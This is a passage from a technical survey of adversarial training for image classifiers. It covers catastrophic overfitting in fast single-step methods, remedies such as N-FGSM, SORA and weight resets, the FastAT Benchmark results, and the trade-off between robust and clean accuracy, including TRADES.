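where $\eta$ is the random start and $\delta$ the step. They proposed a penalty that grows with the share of such images in the batch and with how much the network's outputs change on them. A step that lands beyond a peak in the loss can produce exactly this kind of image, so the idea fits well with epsilon overfitting.

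The timing suggests that abnormal images don't start the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues found that the share of these images in an FGSM training run rose only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. The gradients had changed direction earlier. Training on abnormal images may still worsen a collapse once it has begun.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger pattern, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. According to the paper, the FGSM perturbations for all images of a class share a faint pattern, and the network learns to read the label from it. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

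One test of the idea kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training objective that rewarded new perturbations for differing from that average. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the term raised the final accuracy of random-start training under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76%.

The experiment supports Zhao and colleagues' account but does not rule out other explanations, because several penalties with quite different rationales also prevent collapse. The account also fits poorly with their own observation that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, since a trigger should reveal the class. They reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

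They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average of their layer. Their remedy is a penalty that rises steeply once a weight's distance from its layer's mean exceeds about ten times the mean size of the layer's weights. The penalty kept all three of their runs stable at 16/255. One round of ordinary training on clean images could also rescue a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed.

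### Why training does not undo the damage

None of this explains why a network that was robust a few minutes earlier doesn't return to that state. Pan looked for the answer in the weights, using a running average that many training programs already keep. After each batch, the program updates the average $\bar w$ from the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w.$$

The averaged network held 44 to 46% PGD accuracy throughout the collapse. This is partly because the average changes slowly, with 100 batches of new weights making up only about 5% of it. But the averaged network often stayed robust for much longer. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in an earlier benchmark, it collapsed 6 to 24 rounds later in four and never collapsed in the other seven.

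Pan then tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights and the current ones,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every such line. After the collapse, the same path destroyed 69 to 77% of the network's robustness, mostly beyond $\alpha$ of 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient of the training loss therefore gives the weights almost no push back towards the robust solution.

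This explanation is compatible with most of the others. If the loss peaks along the attack direction, it is no longer locally linear, and an image beyond the peak can be abnormal. A network that classifies attacked images well only at that distance is relying on something like a trigger. Pan uses experiments to describe the same event in terms of weights instead of pixels.

The main disagreement is about what moves the weights. Pan argues that they drift under the random noise of training, without finding a better solution. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had argued that masked gradients are a good way to reach a low training loss, in which case minimizing the loss would move the weights towards masking. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which favours the second view because the network became much better at the task it was training on. Pan's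 runs also used strongly softened labels, which compress differences in loss, and the measurements ended a few hundred batches after the collapse.

Pan's mathematical argument also has a gap. It assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements. The flat path seems well supported, but not the claim that noise alone drives the network along it.

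### Early signs

Testing once per round gives little warning of collapse. Pan checked the logs of the 11 collapsed benchmark runs for standard statistical warning signs, which worked in only three. A 15-point gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a warning sign either, because healthy runs have such gaps too.

A better sign of collapse is that successive attack steps become less aligned. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an attack whose steps add up to a long perturbation when they point the same way and partly cancel when they don't. During an FGSM training run, the perturbations from a two-step version of this attack became markedly shorter as the collapse set in, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

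Teymourian and colleagues get a similar signal without any extra passes. Their measure, PertAlign, compares the gradient that the attack uses with the gradient at the attacked image:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\big(g,\, g'\big), \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y), \quad g' = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta+\delta, y).$$

Single-step training already computes $g$ for the attack. As in the free method, the backward pass for the weight update can also compute $g'$. For small steps, $1 - \text{PertAlign}$ grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature that changes the gradient's direction.

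In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged at about batch 3,825. Gradient alignment fell at the same time as PertAlign but takes extra computation to measure.

Fifty batches is enough time for a program to react. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* proposed switching from single-step training to multi-step PGD when PGD accuracy drops, then switching back once the network has recovered. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) objects that this adds computation. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using PertAlign as the trigger instead, which would make the repeated PGD tests unnecessary.

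### Changing the attack or the loss

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds the missing alignment to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - A(x)\big).$$

The weight update now has to differentiate a quantity computed from gradients. This makes training about three times slower than FGSM training, which loses much of the time saved over ten-step PGD. But the paper's CIFAR-10 runs did not collapse, even at perturbation budgets as high as 32/255 or in training as long as 200 rounds.

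Others have had less success with GradAlign. It collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and the best reached 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

N-FGSM, the unclipped method from *Make Some Noise*, takes no extra passes. It draws noise from twice the budget and then takes one full step:

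$$x' = x + \eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon).$$

The program still keeps colour values within the valid brightness range. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change per value is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{3}\epsilon^2 + \epsilon^2} \approx 1.53\,\epsilon,$$

or about 12.2/255 at the usual budget. That is much more than the 7.1/255 of the clipped random start, yet N-FGSM is more stable, so a shorter perturbation can't be what helps here. Teymourian and colleagues credit the variety of perturbation sizes, which makes it harder for the network to fit one of them.

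N-FGSM still worked at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where it reached 29.23% accuracy under ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90%. Halving the step raised its PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD to 37.08%, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%.

ZeroGrad leaves out the parts of the gradient that are too small to trust. Starting from random noise, it moves each colour value by

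$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} 2\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Where $|g_i|$ is tiny, a full step raises the loss very little to first order, and curvature can easily make the loss fall instead. ZeroGrad skips these values without extra passes. The threshold τ is hard to choose because typical gradients differ between datasets, networks and stages of training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, all three ZeroGrad runs were stable, but they averaged only 10.87% accuracy under AutoAttack.

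SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. Write $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along the attack direction, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\, g^{\top}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top}Hp.$$

If the curvature $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, this is largest at $\alpha^* = -g^{\top}p \,/\, p^{\top}Hp$. Computing $H$ would take too long, but the gradient at the attacked image is about $g' = g + \alpha Hp$ and is already available. Substituting it gives

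$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^{\top}g'}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 if the slope stays the same along the step and drops when the loss starts to level off. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits the step to 2ε. It averages $r$ over recent batches and applies the resulting step size to the next batch, so it needs no extra pass. It draws a separate step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value.

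At 8/255 these settings shorten the step only when $r$ falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 that almost never happened after the first few batches, so the benefit there came from the random variation in step size. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive part lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

The results on CIFAR-10, all from Teymourian and colleagues' runs, show how little separates the remedies that work:

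| Training | Forward / backward passes per batch | AutoAttack, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack, WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2 / 2 | 42.48% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 42.49% | 43.63% |
| ZeroGrad | 2 / 2 | 43.05% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 43.95% | 45.26% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 43.83% | 44.96% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 / 3 | 42.30% | 42.69% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 / 11 | 46.15% | 47.17% |

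GradAlign takes more compute than its pass count suggests, because its backward pass is more expensive to compute. N-FGSM matches SORA here with a much simpler rule. SORA has the advantage on PathMNIST, where it reached 35.54% under AutoAttack with the settings used everywhere else. Even there, a second attack step may be a better use of compute. On another network, two-step PGD reached 43.50% on PathMNIST, while SORA reached 34.76%.

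### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy leaves the attack alone and puts the weights back. After each round, the program tests the network under ten-step PGD on the validation images, which the training protocol does anyway to choose the best checkpoint. Let $p_t$ be the accuracy after round $t$. The rule is

$$\text{if}\quad \max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t > 8 \text{ points}, \quad\text{set}\quad w \leftarrow \bar w.$$

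Resets must be at least three rounds apart and are limited to five in total, which stops the rule from firing endlessly. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, and every collapse Pan observed began with a drop of at least 9.6 points, so a threshold of 8 points separates the two.

The reset adds no compute, but Pan's base training method needs a third forward pass for its two penalties on differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step PGD.

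Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also triggered in only one of the four runs that used it. Since it has no effect until it triggers, the other run that had collapsed without it probably avoided collapse by chance. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the program changes the random numbers, which changes which runs collapse.

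A more convincing test compared two copies of one run that were identical through round 18 but had different reset thresholds. With a threshold of 8 points, the program reset the weights at the first warning, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one round later, when the average already contained too much of the damage, and the network finished at 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed round, without any warning signal, gave 49.99%.

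The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift away from the robust solution and each reset returns the network to worse weights. The protected run ended at 38.34%, about what the averaged weights achieve without resets. The rule also can't react to a collapse that doesn't show up on the validation images. One of Pan's unprotected runs kept 59.2% PGD accuracy on those images while its accuracy on test images fell to 25.6% under 50-step PGD.

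Pan's final AutoAttack scores are slightly above those of multi-step PGD with averaged weights on two of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Pan's method with reset | Multi-step PGD, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.77% |

The reset never triggered in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs that produced these scores, so the gains there come from the base method. That method needed new penalty strengths for each dataset. With one of its penalties left at the CIFAR-10 strength, it scored only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

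## Twenty fast methods compared on equal terms

Most published scores for single-step training come from the method's own inventors, who choose the network and the training settings, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 43.95% under AutoAttack in runs by Teymourian and colleagues and 47.77% in runs by Pan and Yao. This gap of nearly four points comes mostly from the setup, and it is larger than the 2.3 points between N-FGSM and the best fast method in Pan and Yao's runs.

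Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* is meant to remove such differences. They point out that the top entries on *RobustBench* use very different networks, training schedules and amounts of extra data, so a high rank may have little to do with the training method. Even a slightly different weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, can change which of two methods looks better.

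Earlier comparisons often appeared in papers that also proposed a new method. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) compared more than ten fast methods on robustness and training compute, and its own new method did best. That method included weight averaging, which can raise robust accuracy regardless of how good the rest of the method is.

### The setup and the main results

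Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in one program, including 19 fast ones and two versions of multi-step PGD training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Every method ran for 100 rounds without extra images and used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size, random crops and softened labels. For the final tests, they used the version of each network that did best on the validation images.

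They ran everything with three random seeds and recorded GPU time and peak memory as well as accuracy. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
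| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| Free | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| One step, random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |

LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), tries to stop the network from inferring the correct label from the perturbation. It attacks a plain grey image once for each class to get a pattern typical of that class. For each training image, it randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for that image's class before the FGSM step, so that the final perturbation is less predictive of the label.

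NuAT comes from Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (2021). It trains on clean images and adds a penalty for outputs that change under attack. If $F(X)$ holds the network's output scores for a batch of clean images, one row per image, and $F(\tilde X)$ holds the scores for the attacked versions, the loss is

$$\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\|F(\tilde X) - F(X)\|_*.$$

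The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For changes of a given overall size, the norm is largest when they point in many different directions. Sriramanan and colleagues' earlier method, GAT, penalised the squared size of the changes, which they came to think restricted the network too much.

FGSM-RS-CS is single-step training from a random start, with a limit on how far the training loss can jump between neighbouring rounds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this limit in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* because a collapse involves a sudden jump in the loss. In the benchmark, the limit raised the average score by 5.5 points and took no extra time.

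The benchmark may favour its creators' own methods. Pan is the lead author, and Yao a co-author, of the papers behind four of the 19 fast methods: LIET and the three variants FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP. Reimplementing a method involves many small choices, and its inventors know best which ones make it work. The code is public, so others can check those choices. The leading scores are also too close for a firm ranking. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI (another group's method) are within 0.21 points of each other on CIFAR-10.

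### Which multi-step run to compare with

The two multi-step runs in the table differ by six points. According to Pan and Yao, one of them used weight averaging, which added 73 seconds to a run of nearly two hours.

Averaging the weights helps multi-step training by countering robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while still rising on training images. The benchmark's running average covers about the last 2,000 batches, or five rounds, which evens out short-term changes in the weights. Averaging also makes other techniques more useful, such as altering the training images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that, contrary to earlier findings, such alterations could significantly raise robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging.

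Averaging does not always add six points. In other CIFAR-10 runs with the same type of network and number of rounds, it raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 48.68% to 50.26%. The benchmark's run without averaging may therefore have been unusually weak.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, and that it therefore gave none an advantage. If they did, the two multi-step runs should have been identical, but they were not. On their project page, they promise uniform settings but do not mention averaging.

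Memory use suggests that every method except multi-step training without averaging kept an averaged copy of the weights. That method peaked at 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while every other method needed at least 1.39 GB. The gap is almost the same on the other two datasets, although Tiny-ImageNet runs use more than three times as much memory. An extra copy of the weights would have this effect, because its size does not depend on the size of the images.

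Plain FGSM's result supports the same conclusion. It scored 37.28% in the benchmark despite its tendency to collapse, and Pan attributes that score to the averaged weights.

In independent runs by Teymourian and colleagues, ten-step PGD training beat N-FGSM by 2.2 points. In the benchmark, PGD beats N-FGSM by 2.7 points with averaging but trails it by 3.4 points without averaging. The benchmark result with averaging is much closer to the independent one.

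Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training with much less compute, but this depends on which multi-step run is used as the reference. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods scored higher than the multi-step run without averaging, though free training did so by only 0.01 points. None scored higher than the run with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 0.11 points higher than the run with averaging, which is less than the variation between seeds.

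The best fast methods come close to multi-step training in much less time, but they don't clearly beat it. On CIFAR-10, LIET scored half a point lower than multi-step training and took 37% of the time.

### Unstable runs and harder datasets

An average over three seeds can hide a failed run. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Someone with the budget for a single run would probably get a good network but might get a useless one.

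Random-start training varied by 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, while LIET, NuAT and FGSM-PGI all varied by less than 0.2. The procedure probably made the unstable methods look better than they would in ordinary use, because the averaging and choosing the best round can each produce a good score for a network that later collapses.

Some methods were stable on CIFAR-10 and failed on datasets with more classes:

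| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |

NuAT fell from first among the fast methods on CIFAR-10 to last on CIFAR-100, though Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly the same across datasets. Their description does fit the first four rows. The penalty on abnormal images, which the benchmark combined with N-FGSM's noise, also did well on CIFAR-10, at 47.38%, but poorly on Tiny-ImageNet. The benchmark paper doesn't give its Tiny-ImageNet score, but Pan later reported it as 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points.

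NuAT may have failed because of poor tuning. Pan used the same nuclear norm penalty and had to cut its weight from 4 to about 1 on the harder datasets. Researchers who benchmark every method under the same general settings still have to choose values for each method's own settings, and a value that works for ten classes may not work for 200.

But tuning takes compute, and Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast method defeats its purpose if it needs a new search for every dataset. If a group has to try four penalty weights to find one that works, NuAT takes longer in total than a single multi-step run.

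A larger perturbation budget can also break these methods. *Make Some Noise* reports that GAT and NuAT, with their default training, both collapsed on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets. One hint was that NuAT's clean accuracy rose from about 73% at 8/255 to 80% at 16/255, when training against a stronger attack should lower it. Starting from N-FGSM's stronger noise prevented the collapse. The *FastAT Benchmark* covers only 8/255 and one network per dataset, so it can't show which methods would still work with a different budget or network.

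### Rankings that depend on the attack

SSAT, the training method that Kim, Lee and Lee proposed alongside their account of the collapse, kept 51.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. Multi-step training with averaging dropped less, from 54.17% to 50.49%. Most of SSAT's additional drop comes from images that seemed robust only because PGD, even with 50 steps, failed to find adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

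Smaller differences of this kind are enough to change the ranking at the top. These are the CIFAR-10 scores of four methods under both attacks:

| Training | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 |
| Multi-step PGD, weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |

Seven fast methods beat averaged multi-step training under 50-step PGD, one by just 0.01 points, but none did under AutoAttack. A paper that tested only with PGD could have reported LIET as 1.8 points better than multi-step training, although it is slightly worse under AutoAttack.

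Pan and Yao also ran the CR attack, which Pan and colleagues had developed. Its results were within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's for most methods, so it is mainly useful as a cross-check. Where the results differed widely, AutoAttack was the stronger test. ELLE, for example, averaged 39.77% under CR, seven points more than under AutoAttack.

### Time and memory

A method classed as fast can take longer than multi-step training. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, only a fifth less than multi-step PGD. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, it took 35,944 seconds, a quarter more than multi-step training. Its AutoAttack accuracy there was 17.87%, nearly two points lower than that of the averaged multi-step run.

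The better fast methods lost little of their speed advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, although Pan and Yao suggest that the advantage of fast methods narrows there. In their timings, N-FGSM was 3.6 times as fast as averaged multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet. For LIET the ratio fell from 2.7 to 2.5. The saving in hours was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where LIET needed a little over three hours and multi-step training needed almost eight.

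Memory can be a harder limit than time, because a run that needs more memory than the card has will not start. On Tiny-ImageNet, most single-step methods peaked at about 4.6 GB, but FGSM-PCO needed 13.84 GB, FGSM-PGI 18.57 GB and FGSM-MEP-CS 21.21 GB. These three would not fit on the 11 GB gaming card that Wong and colleagues used for their six-minute run.

FGSM-PGI probably uses so much memory because it starts each attack from perturbations computed in earlier rounds and so has to store them. One full-precision perturbation for each of the 98,000 training images takes about 4.8 GB, compared with 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10's smaller images. A program could keep the perturbations in the computer's main memory instead, though it would run more slowly. But LIET was slightly more accurate than FGSM-PGI on all three datasets and used no more than 4.61 GB.

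For a group with one GPU, the gains per hour of training shrink quickly. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS-CS reached 48.64% in half an hour. LIET took 13 minutes longer and scored 1.35 points higher, and averaged multi-step training took 74 minutes longer than LIET to add another half a point.

Every method in these comparisons trains for 100 rounds, so the methods use different amounts of compute. Multi-step training could have completed about 37 rounds in the time LIET took for its full run, but the benchmark does not include a run that short. Such a run might do well, given how quickly multi-step PGD trained on a short schedule in *Fast is better than free*.

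## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Rankings by robust accuracy and training time leave out accuracy on ordinary images, which in most uses are nearly all a network will see. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network against PGD at three perturbation budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with standard training, 89.64% with adversarial training at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, mixing clean images into every batch raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered robust accuracy by about four.

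### A task on which no classifier can do both

Poor training could explain such a drop. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the task itself can also cause one, using an invented problem with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p, \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p, \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

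The strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and an attacker with a budget below 1 can't flip its sign. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve whose centre lies a small distance $\eta$ on the label's side of zero. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature points to the right class only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right class 99.9% of the time.

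An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the centre of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now an error rate, not the attacker's change), then

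$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the cap is 76%. At 95% the cap is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof rests on the fact that attacked weak features look exactly like clean weak features of the other class. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $v$ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The clean error is then

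$$pu + (1-p)v \le \delta.$$

Now take an attacked example whose strong feature is right, which has probability $p$. It looks like a clean example of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gets it right only where it would have got that clean example wrong, so with probability $v$. The same reasoning gives $u$ for attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. Since $p \ge 1/2$,

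$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pv + (1-p)u \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pu + (1-p)v\big) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

In the example, when the strong feature is misleading, a classifier with 1% clean error can follow it at most 20% of the time. In 95% of cases under attack, the classifier can be right only by following the strong feature, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19% (20% of 95%).

The tradeoff in this task does not depend on how the classifier is trained, so more data or compute would not help. Photographs may or may not resemble this task. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. This suggests that photographs might resemble the task, but it is only a correlation across different designs.

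### Choosing a balance with TRADES

If accuracy and robustness compete, it would be useful to control the balance between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a perturbation within the allowed budget can change its answer. One CIFAR-10 network had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 43.39% therefore consists of 15.08% clean error and 28.31% boundary error.

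Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $\delta$ is again the attacker's change, and $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. The attack uses PGD to maximise $D$ instead of the usual loss, and it starts from the clean image plus a little random noise because the gradient of $D$ is zero at the clean image. With ten steps, TRADES needs about as much compute as ordinary PGD training.

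The weight $\beta$ moves the network along the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, the gain was about four points for each point lost. Between β = 3 and β = 5, it was less than half a point. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

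Compared with standard adversarial training using PGD, TRADES mostly exchanges some clean accuracy for robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with both methods on equal terms and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES reached 79.67% clean and 47.62% robust accuracy, while PGD training reached 82.92% and 46.74%. The gain in robustness had looked much larger in 2019, when the TRADES network had 56.61% robust accuracy and Mądry's public one had 47.04%.

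### Whether better training could avoid the cost

A table like the one for β shows results for one training method. A better method might improve both clean and robust accuracy, unless the two inherently conflict for images as they do in the invented task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the images themselves force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An attacker's budget is the most it may change any one colour value, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one colour value. If a cat picture and a truck picture were less than two budgets apart, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both robustly. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 of the brightness range apart, more than three times the 0.063 covered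 by two budgets of 8/255.

They then prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the closest member. A clean image is at least $2r$ from every other class, so an attack smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest, and the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 27/255, more than three times the usual attack budget.

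They conclude from this that the trade-off is not inherent. They reply to Tsipras that the classes in the invented task overlap, because the tails of a bell curve never end, and that the attacker in that task needs a perturbation budget as large as the gap between the class averages.

The measurements do not fully support this conclusion. The classifier in the proof is built from every possible image of every class, while the measured distances cover only existing training and test images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sample from Tsipras's task would show the same separation. With 10,000 weak features, two examples almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one of them, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. Yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new examples from that task cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy. Separation between known images shows only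 that some classifier could be right about those images, perhaps by memorising them.

In one experiment, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly, but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. The network was flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the training images, but it did not do as well on new ones.

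Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. Better training can therefore improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy, though the ordinary network was still nine points more accurate on clean images.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how robust training on a limited training set could reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. They study a learner that picks, from all the linear formulas that match its data, the one with the smallest weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The learner picks (0, 0, 1), so only its first weight is wrong.

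Now add a second input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer. This stands in for the attacked images that adversarial training adds. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. The first weight has improved, but the second was right before and is now wrong. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squared sizes of the first two features, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error on new inputs changes from

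$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2).$$

When $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$, extra information makes the learner worse even though it is correct. The harm disappears once the data determine every weight.

If this explanation is right, the gap in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. The two findings may be compatible, because Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

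Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary network, raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%. The same images raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points. This suggests that limited data causes part of the gap, but it doesn't show that even more data would close the rest.

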